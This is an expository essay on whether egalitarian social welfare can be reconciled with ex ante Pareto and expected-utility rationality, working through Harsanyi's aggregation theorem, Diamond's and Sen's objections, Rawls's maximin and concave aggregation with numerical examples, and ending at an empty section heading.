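# Do egalitarian social objectives require giving up individualism or rationality?

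## Social welfare under risk: the terms and a worked example

Welfare economics studies when one state of society is better than another. Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that uncertainty plays no role in the field's classical works. Actual policies, however, usually have uncertain outcomes. A flood barrier or a pension reform gives each citizen some chance of doing well and some chance of doing badly, and a government has to decide before anyone knows who will be lucky.

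A society making such decisions might want to value equality among its members, respect their preferences wherever they all agree, and choose between risky policies as consistently as a sensible person would. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the last two aims together require the social objective to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, which leaves no room for valuing equality of utility as such. The economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen disputed his premises and his interpretation of the result. The argument is still open. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey wrote that welfare economics had no consensus on how to judge social situations involving risk.

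### Prospects and expected utility

A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. We assume for now that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as they would with a fair coin or a roulette wheel. Economists call this case "risk" and use "uncertainty" for cases like a horse race, where people may assign different probabilities to the same event.

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a prospect p yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on up to xₖ, then

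U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

Why should such numbers exist? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that they exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, the *rationality postulates*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- *Completeness*: any two prospects can be compared, so that either one of them is better or they are equally good.
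- *Transitivity*: comparisons carry along a chain. Anyone who ranks p no lower than q, and q no lower than r, also ranks p no lower than r.
- *Continuity*: if a first prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and some other gamble between them is worse. (So no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could make up for it.)
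- *Independence*: if one prospect is better than another, mixing each of them with the same chance of a third prospect does not change which is better.

Most of the difficulties will come from the independence axiom. Suppose Ann prefers a bicycle to a book. Independence then requires her to prefer a coin flip that gives her a bicycle on heads and an umbrella on tails to one that gives her a book on heads and an umbrella on tails. Both flips give her the umbrella on tails, so it gives her no reason to change her preference between the bicycle and the book. The version of this axiom for states of the world, such as heads and tails, is called the *sure-thing principle*.

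We derive Ann's utilities from her own choices under risk. Suppose that, of the prizes on offer, she likes a holiday best and the umbrella least. We give the holiday utility 1 and the umbrella utility 0. We then offer her a choice between the bicycle for certain and a gamble that pays the holiday with probability s and the umbrella otherwise, and vary s until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at s = 0.7, the bicycle has utility 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives the book utility 0.4. Ann regards the bicycle as interchangeable with a 0.7 chance of the holiday, and the book with a 0.4 chance of it. A fair coin flip between the bicycle and the book is therefore as good for her as a holiday with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The flip's utility is 0.55, which is the average of the two utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress, the averaging only requires substituting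 equivalent prospects for one another and applying the ordinary laws of probability.

Numbers obtained like this are *vNM utilities*, after von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their zero and their unit are arbitrary, because the choice of holiday and umbrella as endpoints was arbitrary. Multiply every utility by 10 and add 3, and the bicycle has 10, the book 7 and the coin flip 8.5, which is still the average. In general U can give way to aU + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius can give way to Fahrenheit. No other change preserves the averaging. Cubing Ann's utilities, for instance, would leave all her prospects in the same order, but the number for a coin flip would no longer be the average of the numbers for its outcomes. (Whether vNM utility also measures *well-being*, how well a person's life goes, is a separate and disputed matter.)

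### From one person to several

A *social welfare function* gives each outcome or prospect a number for how good it is for society as a whole. One such function adds up everyone's utilities, and another takes the utility of the worst-off person. Most functions that economists study depend only on how individuals fare.

Economists call the requirement that society respect unanimous preferences *ex ante Pareto*, after Vilfredo Pareto. In its weak form, if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. In its strong form, society must also prefer the first prospect if someone prefers it and no one prefers the second. Harsanyi called the requirement the *individualism postulate* because it bases social preferences only on individual preferences, and not on, for example, the interests of a state standing above its citizens. *Outcome Pareto* is the same requirement applied only to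 outcomes that are certain.

Adding Ann's utility to Bob's is meaningful only if we can compare them, and so far we have no way to do that. The zero point on Ann's scale is an umbrella, while the zero point on Bob's may be a broken leg. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) separates two easily confused kinds of comparison. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket is comparing differences in utility, or how much each friend would gain. Someone wondering which friend is worse off to begin with is comparing levels of utility. Adding utilities requires only comparisons of differences, while the rule of helping the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels. Harsanyi grants that such comparisons are often wrong, since nobody has direct access to another person's mind, but he denies that this makes them meaningless.

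To value equality, we must be able to compare people's levels of utility. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have utility ½, and then add 5 to every number on Ann's scale. Every sum of their utilities rises by 5, so the ranking of sums doesn't change, but (½, ½) becomes (5½, ½), which no longer looks equal. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) state the contrast formally in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. If only differences are comparable, we can replace each person i's utility uᵢ with aᵢ + buᵢ, where b is the same for everyone but aᵢ can vary. If levels are comparable too, a must also be the same for everyone. The examples below assume that both levels and differences are comparable, so a utility of 0 is the same level for Ann as for Bob, and so is a utility of 1.

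Because utility levels are comparable between people, it also makes sense to require *anonymity*, the condition that swapping who gets which level of utility makes an outcome neither better nor worse. For example, an outcome where Ann has utility 1 and Bob has 0 is exactly as good as one where Bob has 1 and Ann has 0.

Under risk, equality can be judged *ex ante*, before the uncertainty resolves, or *ex post*, after it resolves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, gives American examples of both. People with identical incomes, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, which is equal treatment ex post. The Vietnam draft lottery, calls for jury service and random tax audits treat people equally only ex ante, because everyone faces the same chance but only some are drafted, called or audited. Manski thinks democracies usually follow the ex post sense, though they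 evidently accept many lotteries. *Ex ante egalitarianism* is the view that people's expected utilities should be equal, so a fair chance has value even for the person who loses. *Ex post egalitarianism* is the view that the utilities people end up with should be equal, so fair chances alone are not enough.

### Equal incomes and equal utilities

A sum of utilities can rank an equal society differently from a rich-and-poor one, though people often assume it can't when they hear that such a sum leaves no room for valuing equality. A small calculation shows how the rankings can differ.

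Let Ann and Bob each have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their income, in thousands of pounds a year. The square root is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly as income grows, so both are averse to risk. A coin flip between incomes of 196 and 4 has an expected utility of (14 + 2)/2 = 8, the same as a certain income of 64, even though the flip pays 100 on average.

If a total income of 200 is divided equally between them, their utilities are 10 and 10, which sum to 20. If it is divided into shares of 196 and 4, their utilities are 14 and 2, which sum to 16. Equal division gives the larger sum without anyone placing a value on equality, because an extra thousand pounds adds nearly seven times as much utility at an income of 4 as at an income of 196.

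Any other increasing, strictly concave function could replace the square root. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, describe the setting that the economist Anthony Atkinson used in 1970, where total income is fixed and social welfare is the sum of the same such function applied to each person's income. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one then raises the sum, as long as the poorer person does not end up with more than the richer one. Mongin and Pivato call the hope of getting egalitarian results from concave utility a perennial idea of the utilitarian school.

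The argument depends on people having the same utility function. Sattinger (2019) recounts a case from Sen in which one person gets more utility than another from any given income. For example, if Ann's utility is twice the square root of her income and Bob's is just the square root of his, then at equal incomes of 100, Ann has a utility of 20 and Bob has 10. Dividing the same total income to maximise the sum of utilities gives Ann 160 and Bob 40. Their utilities become about 25.3 and 6.3, and the sum rises from 30 to 31.6. Bob was already worse off when incomes were equal, and he now has less income as well.

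Inequality of income can therefore differ from inequality of utility. Sen gives two reasons in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). Welfare depends on much besides income, including age, health, love and friendship. Even if only income mattered, welfare would be unlikely to rise in proportion to it, so a measure of inequality would give different results for income and welfare. In the square-root example, the incomes 196 and 4 have a ratio of 49 to 1, but the utilities have a ratio of 7 to 1.

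Harsanyi and his critics disagree about what remains once the utilities reflect all of this. Suppose again that Ann and Bob have identical square-root utilities. In one society, each has an income of 100, so their utilities are 10 and 10. In another, Ann has 196 and Bob has 36, so their utilities are 14 and 6. Utility sums to 20 in both, so a plain sum ranks the two societies as equally good. The second society's higher total income exactly offsets its unequal division. Someone who cares about equality of utility will want to say that the first is better.

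### Four prospects for Ann and Bob

Risk sharpens the disagreement, and four prospects are enough to illustrate this. The outcome of each depends on one toss of a fair coin. Each pair in the table gives the utilities, with Ann's first.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fixed inequality) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B (coin flip) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
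| C (shared fate) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| D (equal share) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The two expected utilities add up to 1 in every row. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between B, C and D. They disagree only about A, which Ann likes most and Bob likes least.

The ½ in D is a utility, not half of the prize in B. It stands for whatever outcome Ann and Bob each find exactly as good as an even chance of utility 1 or 0. If utility is the square root of income and the prize in B is one unit of income, D gives Ann and Bob a quarter of a unit each. Splitting the prize equally would give them half a unit each, and so a utility of about 0.71 each.

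The comparison of A with B comes from a two-page comment that Diamond published in 1967, though Mongin and Pivato note that the economist Robert Strotz had offered the same example, or close variants of it, some years earlier. *Fairness and risk attitudes* presents it as a choice about a single good that only one person can have. Ann gets the good for certain under A, while the coin decides who gets it under B. Diamond thought B was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". An ex ante egalitarian will agree, because expected utilities of ½ and ½ are more equal than 1 and 0. But one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 under either prospect, and by anonymity it makes no difference which person gets the good. Someone who looks only at final distributions therefore has no basis for ranking one prospect above the other.

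An ex ante egalitarian has no reason to prefer either B or C, because each person faces the same even chance of 1 or 0 under both. An ex post egalitarian will want to rank C above B, because C leaves Ann and Bob equally well off however the coin lands, while B always leaves one better off than the other.

In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) presents these three prospects together, crediting the philosopher John Broome and the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. He takes the intuitive order to be C best, then B, then A. Harsanyi's sum ranks all three as equally good. Of the two steps in the intuitive order, a purely ex ante view gives only B over A, and a purely ex post view gives only C over B.

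Intuitions about C are less steady than this suggests. Fleurbaey also considers a reading on which utility 0 means death. Exactly one person then dies under A and under B, while under C there is an even chance that nobody dies or that both do. The expected number of deaths is one in all three. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney observed that many people would rather avoid the catastrophe of both dying. They would rank A above C, whereas the ex post egalitarian ranks C above A.

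That leaves C and D. Ann and Bob are equally well off in both, before and after the toss, so equality gives no reason to rank one above the other. But C carries an even chance that both end up at 0, and D rules that out. Someone who cares more about people who are badly off than about gaps between people may want to rank D higher, even though neither Ann nor Bob would give anything up to exchange C for D.

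## Harsanyi's theorem: why the social objective becomes a weighted sum

Three of the four prospects, A (fixed inequality), B (coin flip) and D (equal share), are enough to produce the conflict between equality, individualism and rationality. An egalitarian wants to say that D is better than A. But consider the following steps:

1. Ann is indifferent between B and D, and so is Bob. By *ex ante Pareto*, society is indifferent between them too.
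2. The outcome (1, 0) is exactly as good as the outcome (0, 1), by *anonymity*.
3. B yields (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. If we replace (0, 1) with the equally good (1, 0), B turns into A. By *independence*, replacing one result of a coin flip with an equally good one leaves the flip as good as before, so A and B are equally good.
4. D is as good as B, and B is as good as A. By *transitivity*, D is as good as A.

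So equality of utility has no value here. Anyone who still thinks D is better than A must reject one of the steps. Harsanyi advised egalitarians to reject step 1, while Diamond, who preferred B to A, rejected step 3.

The same argument works for utilities other than 1 and 0. Suppose Ann has utility 14 and Bob has 6. A coin flip between (14, 6) and (6, 14) gives each of them an expected utility of 10, so by the same four steps, (14, 6) is as good as (10, 10). In general, any pair of utilities is as good as an equal pair with the same average. By Strong Pareto, equal pairs with higher utilities are better, so society has to rank all pairs by their average, or equivalently by their sum. For three people, the argument uses a three-way lottery that rotates the utilities among them, and it extends to larger groups in the same way. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) prove a general version in *A Welfarist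 Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* and note that it doesn't need continuity as a separate premise.

### The theorem of 1955

The four steps use anonymity, and so rely on comparable levels of utility. Harsanyi's theorem needs neither. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives the 1955 result essentially as follows. Suppose that n people and society all rank the same set of prospects, and that

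- each person's preferences satisfy the rationality postulates,
- society's preferences satisfy them too, and
- whenever every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

Take any vNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ for the people and any vNM utility W for society. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every prospect p,

W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are the weights. The constant b adds the same amount to every prospect, so it affects no comparison. (Everyone must also agree on the probabilities, because the result breaks down when beliefs differ.)

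In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguishes a person's personal preferences, which favour their own interests, family and friends, from their moral preferences, which are impartial. W represents one person's moral preferences, so "society" need not be a government or a collective mind. Two people could therefore satisfy all the premises and still have different social welfare functions.

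Harsanyi thought the premises were hard to resist. He defended the second by arguing that we should be at least as rational about the common interest as we are about our own. He called the Pareto condition "very weak and hardly objectionable".

None of the premises involves addition, so an example helps show why other formulas fail. Suppose society tries to discourage inequality by maximising the expected *product* of Ann's and Bob's utilities. D scores ½ × ½ = ¼. B scores 0, because one of the two always ends up with 0. C (shared fate) scores ½, because both get 1 on heads. Society therefore ranks C above D and D above B, which violates the Pareto condition because Ann and Bob are indifferent between all three. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any formula other than a weighted sum will violate the condition in some case, as long as society maximises the formula's expected value.

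### A proof for two people

Harsanyi's proof is algebraic. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem just by substituting equally good prospects for each other, much as we did when measuring Ann's utilities. Here is their proof with numbers filled in.

Ann's utilities are 1 for a holiday, 0.7 for a bicycle and 0 for an umbrella. Suppose Bob also likes the holiday best and the umbrella least, and a book has utility 0.5 for him. We write "bicycle/book" for the outcome in which Ann gets the bicycle and Bob gets the book. How good is that outcome for society?

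To set a scale for society, let holiday/holiday have social utility 1 and umbrella/umbrella social utility 0. By strong Pareto, every other combination of these prizes lies between them. Suppose that society finds holiday/umbrella as good as a 0.6 chance of holiday/holiday, with umbrella/umbrella otherwise. Then holiday/umbrella has social utility 0.6. Suppose similarly that umbrella/holiday has social utility 0.4. This society gives somewhat more weight to Ann's holiday than to Bob's, which the theorem's premises allow.

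Now compare two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint flip | bicycle/book | umbrella/umbrella |
| Split flip | bicycle/umbrella | umbrella/book |

In both flips, Ann has an even chance of a bicycle or an umbrella, and Bob has an even chance of a book or an umbrella. So each is indifferent between the flips, and ex ante Pareto requires society to be indifferent too.

The outcomes of the split flip are easy to evaluate because in each of them one person is at the bottom of the scale. Ann is indifferent between a bicycle and a 0.7 chance of a holiday, and Bob gets an umbrella either way. By ex ante Pareto, bicycle/umbrella is therefore as good as a 0.7 chance of holiday/umbrella, with umbrella/umbrella otherwise. Holiday/umbrella is in turn as good as a 0.6 chance of holiday/holiday, so bicycle/umbrella is as good as a 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of holiday/holiday and has social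 utility 0.42. The same reasoning for Bob gives umbrella/book a social utility of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

The split flip is thus worth (0.42 + 0.2)/2 = 0.31 to society. If x is the social utility of bicycle/book, the joint flip is worth (x + 0)/2. Since the flips are equally good, x is 0.62. In other words,

x = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5,

which is Ann's utility times 0.6 plus Bob's utility times 0.4. The argument works in the same way for any other prizes and any other utilities. It also explains why umbrella/holiday had to have social utility 0.4 once holiday/umbrella had 0.6. If we put holidays in place of the bicycle and the book, the joint flip is worth ½, so the two outcomes of the split flip must have social utilities that sum to 1.

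Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace the addition in Harsanyi's weighted sum to the probability calculus. When society maximises expected utility, it multiplies probabilities along a chain of gambles and adds them across alternatives. Ex ante Pareto extends this arithmetic from chances to people by requiring society to be indifferent to whether Ann's good luck coincides with Bob's or comes when he has none.

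An ex post egalitarian denies that requirement. The joint flip resembles C and the split flip resembles B, so someone who ranks C above B will reject the comparison of the two flips, which the rest of the proof needs.

### When outcomes cannot be recombined

The proof assumed that every combination of Ann's and Bob's prizes is possible, but often some are not. A street lamp lights the road for both neighbours or for neither, so there may be no outcome in which only one of them benefits. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's 1955 proof relied on roughly this assumption without stating it, that the philosopher Michael Resnik first pointed this out in 1983, and that Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. They regard it as unobjectionable, because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. The formal version, which d'Aspremont and Mongin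 call Independent Prospects, requires that for each person there are two prospects between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not.

The theorem holds even without the assumption. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border with showing this around 1980. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, and they give a self-contained proof. A small example is enough to show the main idea of their proof.

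Suppose that only four outcomes are possible, with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) for Ann and Bob. No outcome gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0, so we can't recombine freely. But a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin flip between (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2). By the Pareto condition society is indifferent between these flips, which means that

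W(0.2, 0.2) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1) − W(0.8, 0.8).

Society can therefore choose only three of its four numbers freely. A weighted sum has three unknowns, two weights and a constant, so it can match any three numbers. It then matches the fourth as well, because it obeys the same equation. With more people and more outcomes, Peitler and Schlag repeat this step, dropping each outcome whose social utility is determined by those of the others. They stop when people's utilities over the remaining outcomes are varied enough for a weighted sum to reproduce any social ranking.

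A society might also respect unanimous preferences only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) gives a quantitative version of the theorem for this case. If society keeps expected utility and nearly satisfies the Pareto condition, its utility function is nearly a weighted sum. An egalitarian therefore can't gain much equality by relaxing ex ante Pareto a little.

### Sign, uniqueness and size of the weights

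Harsanyi's 1955 premises include only the indifference form of ex ante Pareto, which requires society to be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone is. A society that maximises −u₁ − u₂, and so minimises the total utility of Ann and Bob, meets this requirement. So does a society that maximises Ann's utility and ignores Bob's. Excluding both requires a stronger Pareto condition, and Mongin lists what the stronger forms imply for the weights. If society must rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive. If strong Pareto holds, we can choose weights that are all positive. Harsanyi used the strong form in his 1977 version, and so obtained positive weights for everyone.

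Even then, more than one set of weights may fit. Suppose Ann and Bob have identical preferences and we give them identical utilities. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then give the same social ranking of all prospects as 0.9 and 0.1, or even 2 and −1, so the choice among them is harmless. Once the utility scales are fixed, the weights are unique if no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant.

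The size of the weights is a more serious problem. Since the unit of a vNM utility is arbitrary, we can multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10 without changing society's preferences. We can therefore choose units that make every weight equal to 1. In the proof above, we would say that a holiday is worth 60 to Ann and 40 to Bob, and then add. Society would still favour Ann, but through the choice of units instead of the weights. Harsanyi set the weights equal in this way in the 1970s, and Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies it.

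Writers disagree about whether the theorem contains a hidden comparison between people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Broome thought the theorem assumes that such comparisons are possible, whereas the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk disagree with both. They think the weights only convert each person's utility into social utility, and that adding one person's good directly to another's would be like adding a length to a mass. Harsanyi drew a parallel with probability. In his view, a rational person acts as if they assign probabilities to hypotheses, even when they have too little evidence to do so objectively, and a moral person likewise acts as if they compare people's utilities.

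If utilities are comparable to begin with, anonymity makes the weights equal. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the outcome (1, 0) scores 0.6 and (0, 1) scores 0.4, but anonymity requires them to score the same. Harsanyi adds an axiom of this kind, which he calls symmetry, to obtain the unweighted sum.

Sen also objected that the 1955 theorem concerns only one list of utility functions at a time. If Ann's preferences changed slightly, society could switch from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9 without violating any premise. Utilitarianism, as usually understood, requires weights that don't vary with the utilities they multiply. Mongin responds by considering rules that give a social ranking for every possible list of utility functions. He adds the condition that the ranking of two prospects may depend only on the utilities people get from those two. A single set of weights then applies to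 all lists, and anonymity makes the weights equal. Mongin concludes that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections.

Mongin also proves that once the social ranking depends only on people's utilities, independence is logically equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's utilities and multiply everyone's by the same positive number. This requirement lets the ranking use comparisons of differences in utility, but not the comparisons of levels that equality requires. So a social ranking that satisfies independence and depends only on expected utilities has to ignore levels, even if we know them.

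Suppose, for example, that society ranks D above A because it prefers equal expected utilities, (½, ½), to unequal ones, (1, 0). If we mix each prospect with an even chance of the outcome (0, 1), D becomes a prospect with expected utilities (¼, ¾), and A becomes B, with expected utilities (½, ½). Independence requires the ranking to stay the same, so society must now prefer the unequal utilities (¼, ¾) to the equal ones (½, ½), which reverses its original preference for equality.

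### Equal weights from normalised utilities

If we have no comparable utilities to begin with, one popular remedy is to *normalise* them by giving each person's best option utility 1 and worst option utility 0, and then add the results. This is called relative utilitarianism. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of it by adding axioms to Harsanyi's.

They start with five requirements. The social ranking should satisfy the rationality postulates and strong Pareto. It should be anonymous, which here means that it stays the same if people swap preferences. It should not depend on preferences about options outside the menu, the set of available options. And removing an option from the menu should not affect the ranking of the others. They prove that no rule meets all five requirements. This result is closely related to the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in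 1951.

Peitler and Schlag then relax the last requirement so that removing an option may affect the ranking of the others, unless each person is indifferent between that option and some gamble over the options that remain. If there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, only one rule satisfies the revised requirements. It scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 *within the menu* and adds them with equal weights.

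The argument for equal weights uses a menu with one option for each person, which is the best option for that person and the worst for everybody else. Because the people's situations are symmetric, the axioms imply that society must be indifferent between these options. By Harsanyi's theorem society maximises a weighted sum, and on the normalised scales the sum for each option equals the weight of the person it favours, so the weights must be equal. To extend the result to an ordinary menu, Peitler and Schlag add such options and then remove them, which by the relaxed requirement doesn't change the ranking of the original options.

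An awkward consequence of the result is that the social choice can depend on options nobody would choose. This happens in a kindergarten example that Peitler and Schlag borrow from Pearce. Under option x, four children get 1001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth child is cured. If x and y are the only options, each child's utility is 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse one, so x wins by 4 to 1. Suppose we add, for each of the other four children, an option in which that child dies. Those children now have a much worse option to compare with, so their utility for 1000 toys rises to nearly 1, and y wins by about 5 to 4.

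Peitler and Schlag's second version avoids this by keeping the menu requirement and relaxing the requirement about outside options. Utilities then run from 0 to 1 over everything possible in the setting, whether or not it is currently available. This gives the right answer in the kindergarten example, but someone has to decide what counts as possible.

Normalising also amounts to judging that the distance between worst and best matters equally for everyone. In the earlier case, Ann gets twice as much utility as Bob from any income, and maximising the plain sum gave her 160 of their total income of 200. If the options are all the ways of dividing the 200, normalising makes their utility functions identical, and the sum is then largest when each gets 100. Bob does much better, but only because normalising removes the difference between their utility functions. The rule still places no value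 on equality of the normalised utilities.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published another argument for the same conclusion two years earlier, in 1953. Suppose a millionaire says he prefers capitalism to socialism because he is rich under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. Harsanyi remarks that nobody would call this a moral judgment. If the millionaire instead had to choose between the two systems with an equal chance of occupying any position in either, he could no longer favour himself. If he is rational, he will maximise his expected utility. With n positions, each of probability 1/n, his expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities. With a fixed population, ranking societies by the average is the same as ranking them by the sum.

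The argument requires the observer to imagine having the tastes as well as the income of the person whose place he takes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the Principle of Acceptance, under which the observer in Ann's place prefers whatever Ann prefers. The argument uses this principle as a premise instead of ex ante Pareto.

Suppose the observer gives utility 0.9 to being Ann with a holiday and 0.1 to being Ann with an umbrella. Ann's own utility for the bicycle is 0.7, so being Ann with a bicycle is 0.7 of the way from 0.1 to 0.9, at 0.66. If being Bob ranges from 0.2 with an umbrella to 0.8 with a holiday, being Bob with a book is halfway between, at 0.5. An even chance of being either person then has utility 0.58, which is the value of Ann having the bicycle and Bob the book. A gain on Ann's own scale counts for more than a gain of the same size on Bob's, because the observer thinks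 Ann has more at stake.

The comparisons between people thus come from the observer, and it isn't obvious that all observers would agree. Mongin and Pivato report the economist Prasanta Pattanaik's objection that giving the observer vNM preferences also gives him a particular attitude to risk. Since that attitude is subjective, he argues, observers with different attitudes will arrive at different social welfare functions. Mongin and Pivato add that an observer may well become more impartial by ignoring his taste for luxuries, but if he ignores all of his own preferences, he seems to have given up his identity, and it becomes unclear who is making the judgment.

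Harsanyi conceded that we learn less about the nature of morality from his 1955 theorem than from his impartial observer argument. He valued the theorem because its assumptions were much weaker, in his words "almost trivial".

### Rawls's answer to the same question

The philosopher John Rawls asked nearly the same question but answered it very differently. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. Rawls did not let them assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He argued that they should follow the *maximin* rule and choose the society whose worst-off members fare best.

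Applied to utilities, this rule ranks D above A, because the worse-off person has ½ under D and 0 under A. It also ranks (10, 10) above (14, 6), although the sums are equal. However, maximin gives no weight to equality itself. It ranks (10, 10) no higher than (10, 50), because the worst-off person has 10 in both.

Harsanyi thought that Rawls had set up the thought experiment correctly but made a "technical mistake" in using maximin. He recalled that maximin had been fashionable among decision theorists around 1950, until they noticed its absurd practical implications. For example, suppose that everyone in one society has utility 10, while in another a single person in a million has 9 and the rest have 1000. Maximin selects the first society, however large we make the population or the gain to the others.

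Rawls had three reasons for his rule, according to Mongin and Pivato. He objected to treating unknown positions as equally probable, to expected utility theory, and to using probability to represent this kind of ignorance. They point out that one can accept some of these objections without the others, so there are positions between Harsanyi's and Rawls's that neither considered. One comes from the economists Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil, who keep the impartial observer but represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One of their social welfare functions averages the utility of the worst-off person with the sum of everyone's utilities. If both parts count equally, (10, 10) scores 15 and (14, 6) scores 13. The equal society ranks higher, but a large enough gain to the better-off person could still outweigh a small loss to the worse-off one.

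## Concave aggregation: Sen's alternative and the two places to take the expectation

An earlier example used the square root to turn income into utility. We can also take the square root of each person's utility before adding. Two societies with utilities (10, 10) and (14, 6) have the same sum of utilities, but their sums of square roots are 6.32 and 6.19, so the equal society now ranks higher. This method, *concave aggregation*, adds up a concave function of each person's utility, so a gain in utility counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) write in *Multi-Profile Welfarism* that the plain sum gives priority to those who benefit most.

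In 1975 Harsanyi criticised Sen for proposing that social welfare be a nonlinear function of utilities. Sen was more cautious in his own texts than this criticism suggests.

### What Sen proposed

In *On economic inequality* (1973), Sen proposed the Weak Equity Axiom. Suppose a fixed total income is to be divided between Ann and Bob, and Bob is worse off than Ann whenever their incomes are the same, perhaps because his health is poor. The axiom requires the best division to give Bob more income than Ann. Maximizing the plain sum of utilities can give Ann more instead, as in the earlier case where she gets twice as much utility as Bob from any income and receives 160 to his 40.

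In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen (1974) weakened the axiom so that Bob need only get at least as much as Ann, and added two more axioms. Under the first, if everyone has the same welfare function, any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. Under the second, taking a little from the worst-off person can be acceptable if someone only slightly better off receives it, along with a large enough transfer from someone rich.

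The plain sum violates the Weak Equity Axiom, as Bob's 40 shows. Maximin violates the other two axioms. It is indifferent to a transfer between two people when a third is worse off than both, and it never allows the worst-off person to lose anything. To prove that all three axioms are compatible, Sen gave a rule that weights incomes by rank. With n people, the poorest person's income counts n times, the next poorest person's n − 1 times, and so on, down to once for the richest person's. For a fixed total income, maximising this weighted sum is equivalent to minimising the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

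Sen did not recommend the rule. It depends only on incomes, not on welfare, and it fails the stricter axiom of 1973. He concluded that judgments about distribution involve both levels of welfare and gains in welfare, that the sum leaves out the levels and maximin leaves out the gains, and that "a more complete theory is yet to emerge".

Harsanyi thought Sen was claiming that social welfare depends on the average utility and on how widely utilities vary, much as the value of a lottery ticket might depend on its average prize and its risk. He objected that this relationship holds for amounts of money but not for utilities, since a vNM utility already includes a person's attitude to risk. Sen replied in 1976 that this theory was a figment of Harsanyi's imagination. He wrote that a nonlinear function of vNM utilities "would have been grotesque" and that he had never suggested one. He added that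 in 1973 he had explicitly criticised even the assumption that social welfare is a sum of separate terms, one for each person.

He did allow a nonlinear function of *other* welfare numbers, and illustrated it with an imaginary conversation. In a version with Ann and Bob, one state gives them welfare levels of 10 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 2. The speaker prefers the second state, although its sum is 7 rather than 10. On Saturdays the speaker's choices violate the rationality postulates, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply. On Sundays they satisfy the postulates, yet the speaker still prefers the second state.

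The speaker also has vNM utilities for being in each person's position, and these differ from the welfare levels:

| Position | Welfare level | vNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann in the first state | 10 | 10 |
| Ann in the second state | 5 | 7 |
| Bob in the second state | 2 | 4 |
| Bob in the first state | 0 | 0 |

The vNM utilities sum to 10 in the first state and 11 in the second, so the speaker maximises their sum, as the theorem requires. But vNM utility rises by 2 per unit of welfare between levels 0 and 2, by 1 per unit between 2 and 5, and by 0.6 per unit between 5 and 10, so the same social ranking can be represented as the sum of a concave function of welfare. This reply works only if there are meaningful welfare numbers besides vNM utilities, which Harsanyi denied.

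In *Non-Linear Social Welfare Functions* (1977), Sen called Harsanyi's critique "interesting and important" but explained why he still disagreed, and noted that it addressed only a small part of his lecture. Sen endorsed a set of conditions on fair division but never settled on a formula. A concave function of vNM utilities is still worth examining because it is the most direct way to build a concern for equality into Harsanyi's framework.

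### The isoelastic family

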